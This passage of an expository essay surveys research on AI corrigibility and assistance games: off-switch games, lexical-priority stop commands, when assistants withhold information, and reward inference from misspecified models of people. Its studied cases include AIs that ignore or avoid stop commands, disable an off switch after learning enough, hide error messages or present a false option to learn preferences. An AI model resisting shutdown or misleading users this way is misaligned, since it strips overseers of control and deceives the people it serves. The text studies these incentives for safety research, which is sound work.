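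| | Rational person | Person who makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| AI uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always optimal | Depends on the AI's uncertainty and her error rate |

The tie in the top left disappears if answering the AI causes the person any loss. An AI that is certain then never defers, even to a rational person. An uncertain AI defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the loss. In the running example, asking a rational person stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds 0.20.

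Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. This follows from the table, because such an AI treats its estimate as certain. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give point predictions without a measure of uncertainty.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the model to a person with more than one goal. Suppose one drug works faster and another has milder side effects. A doctor who cares about both may find the drugs incomparable, meaning that neither is better overall and they are not equally good either. If a questionnaire forces her to pick one, she may weigh speed more heavily on one day and side effects on another, so her answers will vary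 although she has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that her choices look like those of an error-prone person, and that they look noisier when the two goals conflict more sharply. According to the table, an AI that is certain of her utility would then never defer to her. The researchers note that developers commonly use such forced choices to collect preference data for language models.

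Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting the person answer that the options are incomparable and by giving the AI a separate utility for each goal. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better for all her goals. This is weaker than the original theorem because, if the proposed drug is better for one goal and worse for the other, acting at once may also be undominated, and the result does not require the AI to wait. As a further design choice, they have the AI take no action when it cannot compare its options.

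### Should obedience depend on her competence?

In all these models, the AI accepts correction only when its own estimates imply that correction is useful, but an off switch is needed most when those estimates are wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the problem as two conditions: the AI must have calibrated uncertainty about its objective, and it must model the person's interventions as sufficiently rational. Deference weakens if either fails. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, a condition the cautious supervisor would violate.

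Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error can remove an AI's incentive to let a person overrule it, even if the AI believes that the person errs less than 1% of the time. In his game, an action is worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, and only she knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI calculate the −50 as +54. The faulty AI is still uncertain, but it expects a benefit either way, so no instruction from her can change its decision. It ignores her order to stop, and in 5% of all cases the result is a loss of 50. This is an average loss of 2.5, more than the game can earn in all the other cases. If the designer hard-wires the AI to obey the stop command, the person can secure an expected utility of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can.

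An AI also has less to gain from asking a person what she wants if it can find out by other means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, deferring gains it nothing and loses utility if she ever errs. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Refusing to defer would do no harm if the AI had learned the truth, but it may have considered only wrong hypotheses. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

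Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI may not value learning, and that even one that does may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person when that person sees only part of the situation.

One reply is that obedience should depend on competence, as the toddler example suggests. At β = 1, the person in the worked example gets 1.40 on average if the AI acts alone and 1.36 if it asks her, so she is better off by her own standards if it doesn't ask. This is a good argument for routine advice, where someone can check the AI's estimates against results, but a poor one for an emergency stop, because it assumes the AI's probabilities are right.

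Carey would instead make shutdown depend on much less, using a small module with verified code that watches for the stop command and overrides everything else, in an AI with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework, although the fixes he tried did not achieve it. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down made it shut itself down when it was working properly. Compensating it for the reward it would lose worked only if avoiding the button left it slightly worse off, so a small benefit from avoiding the button was enough to make this fix fail.

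Benavoli and colleagues respond by giving the stop command lexical priority. The AI ranks its options first by whether they comply with her current command to stop or continue, and uses their value for the task only to break ties. A large finite bonus for compliance would not be enough, because the gains from a long enough series of tasks could outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make all compliant options equally valuable, so the AI could not choose between them. Under lexical priority, the AI's estimate of her competence still affects whether it consults her about the task, but no longer affects whether it obeys her order to stop.

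Lexical priority requires obedience to be built in, whereas the original attraction of the off-switch game was that obedience followed from the AI's uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement lexical priority. They also assume that the person's errors affect only her preferences about the task, since a stop command is simple enough for a fallible person to use correctly. The designer, instead of the AI, has therefore judged her competent to use the switch. A car with this design would stop if the toddler told it to, so something else has to make stopping safe. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's autopilot, which a crew can switch off safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

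## Can an assistant help an imperfect person by showing less?

An assistant that summarizes a long document selects what its user sees, as does software that shows a doctor a recommendation without the laboratory report behind it. A rational person who decides alone cannot gain from seeing less. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an AI that shares a person's goals exactly would ever keep something from her for her own benefit. They proved that it sometimes would when it cannot tell her what it knows, when it needs to learn what she wants, or when she chooses with Boltzmann noise.

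### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which the person and the AI each see only part of the world. An action by the AI interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. They avoid the word "deception" because her beliefs stay calibrated if she knows the AI's strategy.

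Often an assistant does best by hiding nothing. Suppose an AI tries to install a program on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the AI turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. An AI that plays this game optimally therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human ratings can reward an AI for hiding error messages.

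The general theorem applies when the AI has no private information, meaning that the person could work out everything it has observed from her own observations. In that case, some optimal pair of strategies contains no interfering actions. The proof reuses the garbling argument. If the AI sometimes hides something in an optimal pair, it could show her the fuller signal instead. She knows when it would have hidden something, so she can garble the signal herself, act exactly as before and get the same payoff.

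An AI that has private information can also avoid interfering if it can send the person unlimited messages, because it can pass on everything it observes. In both cases, she can take what she sees at face value, but she must play her part of an optimal pair of strategies. With messages, she must also absorb everything the AI sends, instantly and without effort. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real people and AIs will sometimes fail to understand each other. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, more communication never lowers the shared payoff in optimal play, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less.

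### Filtering a list

An AI that cannot send messages may have to hide some things to communicate others. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. She can see which versions are available, but only the AI can see which work with the other software on the machine. The AI can remove versions from her list. If four versions are available and only one works, she has a one-in-four chance of picking it from the full list, but she will always pick it if the AI removes the other three. Every optimal pair of strategies for her and the AI involves removing versions.

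Whether she loses information depends on what she knows about the AI's strategy. If she knows nothing about it, she learns less from a list without version 7 than from the full list. But if she knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole strategies, which they call policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give a more informative signal to a person who knew which policy the AI was using. Each removal from the list is an interfering action, but the policy as a whole does not interfere.

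They prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair without interference at the level of strategies. They pick, from the AI strategies that belong to an optimal pair, one that leaves the person with the least uncertainty (entropy) about the state. A more informative strategy would leave her with even less uncertainty and, by the garbling argument, would also be optimal, so no such strategy can exist.

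The person in the CUDA example chooses well even if she takes the short list at face value. But she may then believe that version 7 is unavailable, and if she later needs it for another machine, she won't look for it.

### Learning what she wants

In Emmons and colleagues' next example, a person has information the AI lacks. She is choosing between two computers in a cluster, where some computers specialise in graphics chips and others in ordinary processors made by Intel or AMD. Both of today's options specialise in ordinary processors, and getting her favourite brand is worth 1. Later the AI must choose a kind of computer for her, and the right kind is worth 10.

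Suppose the AI initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either kind. If it describes today's computers truthfully, she picks her favourite brand, and the AI learns nothing about the later choice. The expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it presents one of the two as a graphics computer, her choice reveals which kind she prefers, but she gets her favourite brand only half the time. The expected total is then 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. She and the AI could instead agree on a code, such as picking the left-hand computer if she prefers graphics chips. This would reveal the same preference without interference and also yield 10.5, but people seldom use such codes.

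The result assumes a person who picks what she likes best at each moment. Letting the AI send her messages does not remove the incentive, but letting them both send messages does. If she can state her preference, she gets her favourite brand today and the right kind later, for a total of 11. In this example, asking her is better than misleading her as long as the question lowers her total by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking becomes cumbersome when the AI has many decisions to make. Even so, inventing a graphics computer shows her something false, which is much harder to defend than shortening a list.

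### The manual and the summary

In the examples so far, one party had private information. Boltzmann noise gives the AI a reason to interfere even if neither does. A person must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies the better flag but omits the values. After reading the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. At β = 1, her results are as follows.

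| What she reads | Gap between the flags | Picks the better flag | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, both cases together | 1 or 7 | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

A fully aligned assistant would therefore give her the summary. The garbling argument fails here because it assumes a person can read the manual and then choose as if she had read only the summary, but a Boltzmann chooser chooses more carelessly once she learns that the difference is small.

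Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β above 0, there is a game in which the AI must interfere, both by its actions and by its whole strategy, even though neither party has private information. The proof rescales the rewards to suit β, so for a person with β = 10, the better flag is worth 0.1 or 0.7, and the benefit of the summary shrinks from 0.066 to 0.0066.

When the values stay at 1 and 7, the proposition still allows the manual to be better than the summary at some values of β. At β = 0.5, her average utility is 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, and the two are equal at a β of about 0.77. Her average utility for a given gap is gap / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). As the gap grows, this curve bends upwards until β × gap reaches about 2.4, and downwards after that. The summary replaces the two possible gaps with their average, which lowers her utility if both lie on the upward-bending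 part of the curve and raises it if both lie on the downward-bending part.

Emmons and colleagues extend the pattern to any single decision. More information is at least as good as less if β is low enough. If β is high enough, the person gains from seeing a detail that could change which action is best, but the AI should withhold any detail that changes only how much better the best action is than the others.

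### Simulated shoppers

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees one attribute of every product, and in the main version the AI sees the other attribute for two of them. The AI can hide products, and the person chooses among the rest based on the attribute she sees, with Boltzmann noise. The AI does best when it hides the products with the lowest expected value on the attribute she cannot see.

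The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100. The average payoffs at the two extremes can also be calculated exactly.

| Products hidden | Random choice (β = 0) | Perfect choice on what she sees (β infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If someone chooses almost at random, the AI should hide four products and so make the choice itself. For someone who chooses more accurately, hiding too many products wastes her own information, but hiding one still helps a little because it conveys some of what the AI knows. When the AI had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The best number of products to hide rose with the amount of private information the AI had.

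A noisy person should therefore get the full manual in one example but see almost none of the products in the other. This is because she can't pick a hidden product by mistake, but she can still pick either flag after reading a summary of the manual. These results come from programmed choosers, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Is the manual too long, or too precise?

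The person's errors in this calculation depend only on the gap between the two expected utilities, not on the length of the text. A one-line note giving the exact values would produce the same 3.86 as the long manual, and a hundred pages that revealed only which flag was better would produce the same 3.93 as the summary. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the manual's disadvantage to its length, saying that the person is more likely to misread it because it is more complicated.

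The story would need a model in which errors also depend on how hard the options are to compare. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the probability of each choice depends on the difference in value between the options, divided by a measure of how hard they are to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes related models in which easier comparison gives a person more precise signals about her options, so she chooses less randomly.

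If reading the long manual halves her β from 1 to 0.5, her average utility with the manual is 3.71, 0.22 lower than with the summary. A short note with the exact values would recover 0.15 of this without hiding anything from her, and only the remaining 0.07 comes from leaving the values out. Reading effort is therefore mainly a reason to make the text shorter and clearer.

Even that 0.07 depends on treating her noise as error. In McFadden's interpretation of the same formula, when she picks the worse-looking flag, she has a personal reason that the analyst cannot see. Her average utility, including that personal component, is log(Σ exp(β U(a)))/β, up to a constant. At β = 1, this gives 4.16 with the manual and 4.02 with the summary. Her choices are the same under both interpretations, but under McFadden's the manual is better for her, because it lets her see when the difference is small enough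 to choose by her own reasons.

### When attention has a price

Other models include the effort. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much effort to put into investigating for herself. In their example, 30% of patients gain 1 from a treatment, 60% lose 3 and 10% gain 3. Without AI, she investigates, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, before subtracting 0.244 for her effort. With an AI that perfectly identifies the 10% who gain 3, she treats only those patients and doesn't investigate further, so her decisions are worth only 0.300.

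She is still better off when her effort is counted, because her net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300. A hospital that cares only about its patients might prefer to withhold the flag. An AI that identified all three groups would be better still for the hospital, raising the value of her decisions to 0.6. Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot lower the quality of decisions in this way when there are only two states. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions, because the person may stop investigating too soon.

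A well-meaning adviser may also want to direct a person's limited attention. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, prove that full information is always best only if the problem involves a single issue. With several issues, the adviser may withhold information on one so that the person attends to another. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false statements as uncertain. When it takes more effort, she should emphasise only the positive or only the negative side of some uncertain ones.

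The teacher's restricted version improves the student's exam results, but it cannot leave him better off by his own standards, which take effort into account, because he could have ignored any part of the full material. The flag summary does raise the person's utility by her own standards, at least if her noise is error.

### When is a short summary help?

A summary clearly helps if the omitted details could not change what the person should do. An assistant can easily misjudge this because it may not know all her options. Suppose that using either flag requires rewriting a script, which lowers the flag's value by 2. She could also leave the script alone, which is worth 0. Rewriting is worthwhile if the better flag is worth 7 but not if it is worth 1. At β = 1, she averages 2.27 with the manual and 1.70 with the summary. Hiding the values therefore loses her 0.57, whereas it gained her 0.07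 without the extra option.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 participants viewed mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none.

Under Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models, Claude has a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive, which rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis. By this standard, the short software list is acceptable under the heading "compatible versions" but misleading under "available versions", and the invented graphics computer is misleading under any heading. The case for showing less also weakens if the adviser has interests of its own, since Feng and colleagues find that such an adviser should tell less rational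 users more.

Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an AI is interfering and letting them override it. For the manual, this could mean a summary with a link to the full text. The Boltzmann model supports this design. In that model, a person who reads and understands everything and then chooses between two actions loses at most about 0.28/β on average, so hiding details from her can gain her at most that much. There is no such limit on how much she could lose if the assistant hides something important.

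## What happens when the assistant misjudges how a person chooses?

An assistant that recommends a drug or shortens a manual needs to know what the person wants. People rarely state their goals in full, so the assistant often has to infer them from past choices. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes a model of how people choose and finds the reward function that best explains what a person did. If the model of the person is wrong, the assistant may learn the wrong goal and give advice that serves it.

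### Reading a goal from choices

Suppose prescribing software wants to learn whether a doctor prefers a fast drug or a mild one. Under one hypothesis the fast drug is worth 1 more to her, and under the other the mild drug is worth 1 more. The software starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula for p(choice | θ), the likelihood of each choice under hypothesis θ:

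P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Π p(choice | θ)

At β = 1, she picks the drug she prefers 73% of the time, so each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the chosen drug by 2.72. If she prescribes the fast drug to seven patients and the mild one to three, the software calculates a 98% probability that she prefers the fast drug.

But suppose the software preselects the fast drug, and the doctor accepts it without thinking for 60% of patients. For the rest, she chooses with β = 1. If she prefers the mild drug, she still prescribes the fast one 71% of the time, so seven out of ten is about what we would expect. A model that included the habit would give an 80% probability that she prefers the mild drug. The Boltzmann model leaves the habit out, so it counts her default choices as evidence that she prefers the fast drug. More data makes this worse because it raises the probability the software assigns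 to the wrong preference.

A wrong value of β does less damage. If the software assumes β = 2, it becomes overconfident but still favours the same drug, because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that for sequences of decisions too, the inferred reward function ranks all possible strategies in the same order as the true one, however wrong the assumed β is. The error matters only when the assistant has to weigh the strength of her preference against something on another scale, such as a price.

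### How close does the model have to be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly right one is good enough. They measured the gap between the model and the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the choices the person really makes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the person's true probability of making that choice to the model's probability. It is zero when the two probabilities agree for every choice.

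The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as setting a dose. For any model of how people choose, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation but whose true reward function is very far from the one the assistant infers. The recorded actions are also the most likely ones for that person.

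In a simplified version of their example, a doctor sets a dose a between 0 and 1. She favours either high doses (utility a) or low ones (utility 1 − a), and the record contains a single dose of 0.9. With β = 1, this dose is 2.2 times as likely to come from a doctor who favours high doses as from one who favours low doses, so the assistant concludes that she favours high doses. In fact she favours low doses, but she is about ten times as likely as the model predicts to choose a dose within 0.0005 of 0.9. Given this quirk, the recorded dose is 4.5 times as likely to come from a doctor who favours low doses as from one who favours high doses. The quirk affects fewer than 1% of her choices, and the KL divergence is only 0.009. Narrowing the band around 0.9 shrinks the divergence towards zero, but the assistant still draws the wrong conclusion.

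The proof places a quirk like this around every action in the record. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, because a person's quirks would have to coincide with the data. This doctor's next dose would almost certainly fall outside the band and would probably be low.

Their positive result needs two conditions. One reward function must fit the person's behaviour better than all others, and the choice probabilities must be strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfy

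E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence, averaged over the situations she meets

With plenty of data, the assistant picks the θ̃ that gives her choices the highest average log-probability. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability under the true θ* is lower than under θ̃ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. It is lower than under her real choice probabilities by exactly the KL divergence. No θ can score higher than the real probabilities, so the gap between θ̃ and θ* is at most that divergence, and the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence.

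Suppose a doctor values one drug 1 unit more than another and β = 1, so the model predicts that she picks it 73.1% of the time. If she actually picks it 75% of the time, the assistant infers a difference of 1.10. If she picks it 80% of the time, the assistant infers 1.39. When the difference must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the errors to 0.13 and 0.49. The actual errors are 0.10 and 0.39. For the doctor who accepts defaults, the theorem's bound is 2.8 and the actual error is 1.9, which is enough to reverse her preference. The bound holds for her too, but it doesn't rule out serious errors when the model leaves out a strong habit.

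Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation task in which moving up is best when the reward is low or high, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For a short-sighted person, the bound is proportional to the difference between her discount factor and the one the assistant assumes. This bound is very loose. In one of their grid tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, it allows a divergence of up to 500 for a person whose factor is 0.97. Even a model that gave each of her usual actions a probability of one in a thousand would diverge by only about 7.

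Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour closer to a model trained on these recordings. But the assistant had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

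Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic, partly because they measure error differently. They compare reward functions by how each one ranks strategies, because two functions can have very similar parameters and still rank all strategies in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead the assistant to infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

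A small error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot because a person's rewards may include large amounts that cancel out. A plan that gives a reward of −900 now and 1,000 in the next period is worth nothing to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, so it doesn't affect her choices. At a discount factor of 0.91, the same plan is worth 10, which could outweigh all the rewards that do affect her choices. This cannot happen in a task with one unknown number, but Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They suggest that considering fewer reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still included.

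### When a bias is worth knowing

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. A rational doctor who always picks the better drug reveals which one she prefers but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational doctor with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the difference in value is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so an assistant that knows her β can learn the size of the difference from how often she makes mistakes.

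Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated decision problems. The assistant knew each person's bias exactly. With enough data, it learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at some setting of every bias except the one based on prospect theory (in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains).

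The effect was large in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the assistant learned almost nothing about which one they had. Those who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when they cared a lot about speed, so the assistant could effectively narrow the four possibilities to two.

These gains depend on a correct model. When the assistant assumed Boltzmann choice and the simulated person had some other bias, its inferences were often so poor that it would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid, a person can walk to a nearby reward or a more distant one, but she plans at most four steps ahead and never considers the distant one, so she goes to the nearby reward even if it is much smaller. A Boltzmann-rational person would do so only if the nearby reward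 were not much smaller, so the assistant concludes that it is not much smaller.

A doctor under pressure may prescribe painkillers because she thinks only about the next few days. Software that treats her as someone who considers long-term effects but makes random errors will infer that she puts little value on long-term recovery, and may stop suggesting physiotherapy.

Chan and colleagues found that an assistant that modelled the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong usually still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The same was true of an assistant that confused two forms of short-sightedness. They averaged over a few dozen reward functions, whereas Skalse and Abate's seemingly conflicting result on discount factors concerns the worst case over all reward functions.

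### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

An assistant might try to learn a person's biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish them. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The assistant sees only the behaviour p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

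Consider a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic whenever she is in doubt. She may be a cautious doctor who wants to cure her patients and overestimates the risk of infection. But her records fit at least three other accounts equally well:

- She is perfectly rational, and what she values is doing exactly what she does.
- She values nothing and prescribes by reflex.
- She wants the opposite of what a cautious doctor wants, and gets every decision backwards.

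More records would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant already knows what she would do in every situation. Interviewing her would not help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and the assistant would need a theory of how they relate to her goals.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward together generate the behaviour, so their description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The accounts of the rational doctor and the reflexive doctor consist of that description plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. A reasonable account is longer because it has to specify many details of a person's biases. In one experiment,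 for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account that reverses both the doctor's goals and her planning adds little more than two minus signs to the reasonable one, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange accounts are simple, but their claim that the reasonable account is much more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Their reasoning may also apply too broadly. Physicists explain the history of the universe by separating laws from initial conditions. One could divide that history in ways as trivial as the strange accounts, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A defender of their argument can answer that simplicity is enough for predicting what a person will do, and is not enough only when an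 assistant has to improve on what she does.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and they propose building such assumptions into AI systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a reward function may describe human values poorly. If so, there is no one true pair of reward function and planner to find.

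### Learning from people whose goals are known

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names two ways to improve models of people: using findings from psychology and learning the models from data. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the second for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant does not know which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player wants.

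The researchers recorded five people over 18 games, half of which included an expert human helper, and compared eight models of the player. Two models chose actions to maximise reward, one of them by approximating the Boltzmann model. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table gives results for four of the eight. The prediction error is the average negative log-probability that each model assigned to real people's actions when they played alone.

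| Model of the player | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, close to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | n/a | 80% |

An error of 12.23, measured in natural logarithms, means that the Boltzmann-like model gave a typical human action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Pure imitation gave it about 1 in 7, but the pure imitator built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the model that combined imitation and planning. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained only to imitate one.

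This success does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the experimenters supplied the missing assumption. They showed each player a blueprint and assumed the player was trying to build that house. With the goal known, they could attribute any difference between ideal and actual play to the player's habits. A hospital could do something similar with simulated patients, but no one can assign a doctor the values she holds in her own practice.

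### Guarantees that give the person a part

So far the person has acted as she normally would, and the assistant has had to work out why. Some guarantees instead require her to act in a specified way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the person learns her current preference and acts, then the assistant responds to her action and sees the reward.

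If the person and the assistant both follow the prescribed algorithms, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The assistant's strategy is a list with one response for each of the person's actions, and she picks the entry that best suits her current preference. The fraction arises because a new entry adds less when the list already serves her well. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

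The assistant's task is easier than the person's. It runs a separate learning routine for each action the person might take, and needs information only about its own options and the rewards. The person must enter all her past preferences into an optimisation program before every round. The program returns a joint plan, and she plays her half of it regardless of what the assistant is doing. If the program makes random choices, it must reuse the same random numbers in every round so that the plan rarely changes.

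The plan changes about √T times over T rounds, and after each change the assistant must learn its new responses by trial and error, so the total shortfall grows like T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds this is about 1,000, or 10% of the rounds, ignoring constants that depend on the number of actions. If she and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, she can spell out its new strategy through a sequence of actions, and the shortfall drops to about √T, or 1% of the rounds in the same example.

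No real user would do any of this by hand. Software might do it for her if she could tell it her preference in every round, but then she could also tell the assistant. If she just picks whatever seems best to her in each round, the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The theorem also assumes that her preferences do not depend on earlier rounds, which would be false for a music listener whose taste is shaped by the assistant's recommendations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when preferences do depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn.

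### Teaching in a single move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, assume less about the person. She only needs to consider what the assistant will learn from her actions when she chooses them. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

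A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either position is fine, so she picks the side half the time. Suppose the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b. After it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.2, this is one third, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and completes it. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can do nothing to get it. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because 2b/(1 + b) is already the limit as β goes to infinity.

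A person who is teaching anticipates how the literal robot would respond. The table shows the total reward she expects from each action at b = 0.2 if she imagines a slightly noisy robot (β = 1).

| Her block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should now place her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape, and on top only if she wants the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot that expects this "pragmatic", and it can infer her goal with certainty from one move. They prove that this pair of strategies is optimal whenever each goal has its own teaching actions and she loses nothing by using them. The proof applies in the limit of perfect rationality. The difference between her options comes entirely from the noise of the robot she imagines, so if that robot is nearly decisive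 and b is below one third, she must be extremely precise for her move to be clear.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier alignment research doubted the value of pragmatic robots, which may fail when the person is not trying to teach. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome because it responds more to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This argument can be tested using the average rewards at b = 0.2 for robots that always take the action they estimate to be best.

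| | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Their reply is correct about control. Even a literal person who wants the wide shape always gets it from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. But a literal person who wants the tall shape gets the wrong one from the pragmatic robot half the time, because she sometimes places her block at the side without meaning anything by it. Since four in five people want the tall shape, literal people get the shape they want less often on average. The pragmatic robot does better overall only if more than half of its users choose their moves to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task, and it would take an experiment to find out how many people choose their moves this way.

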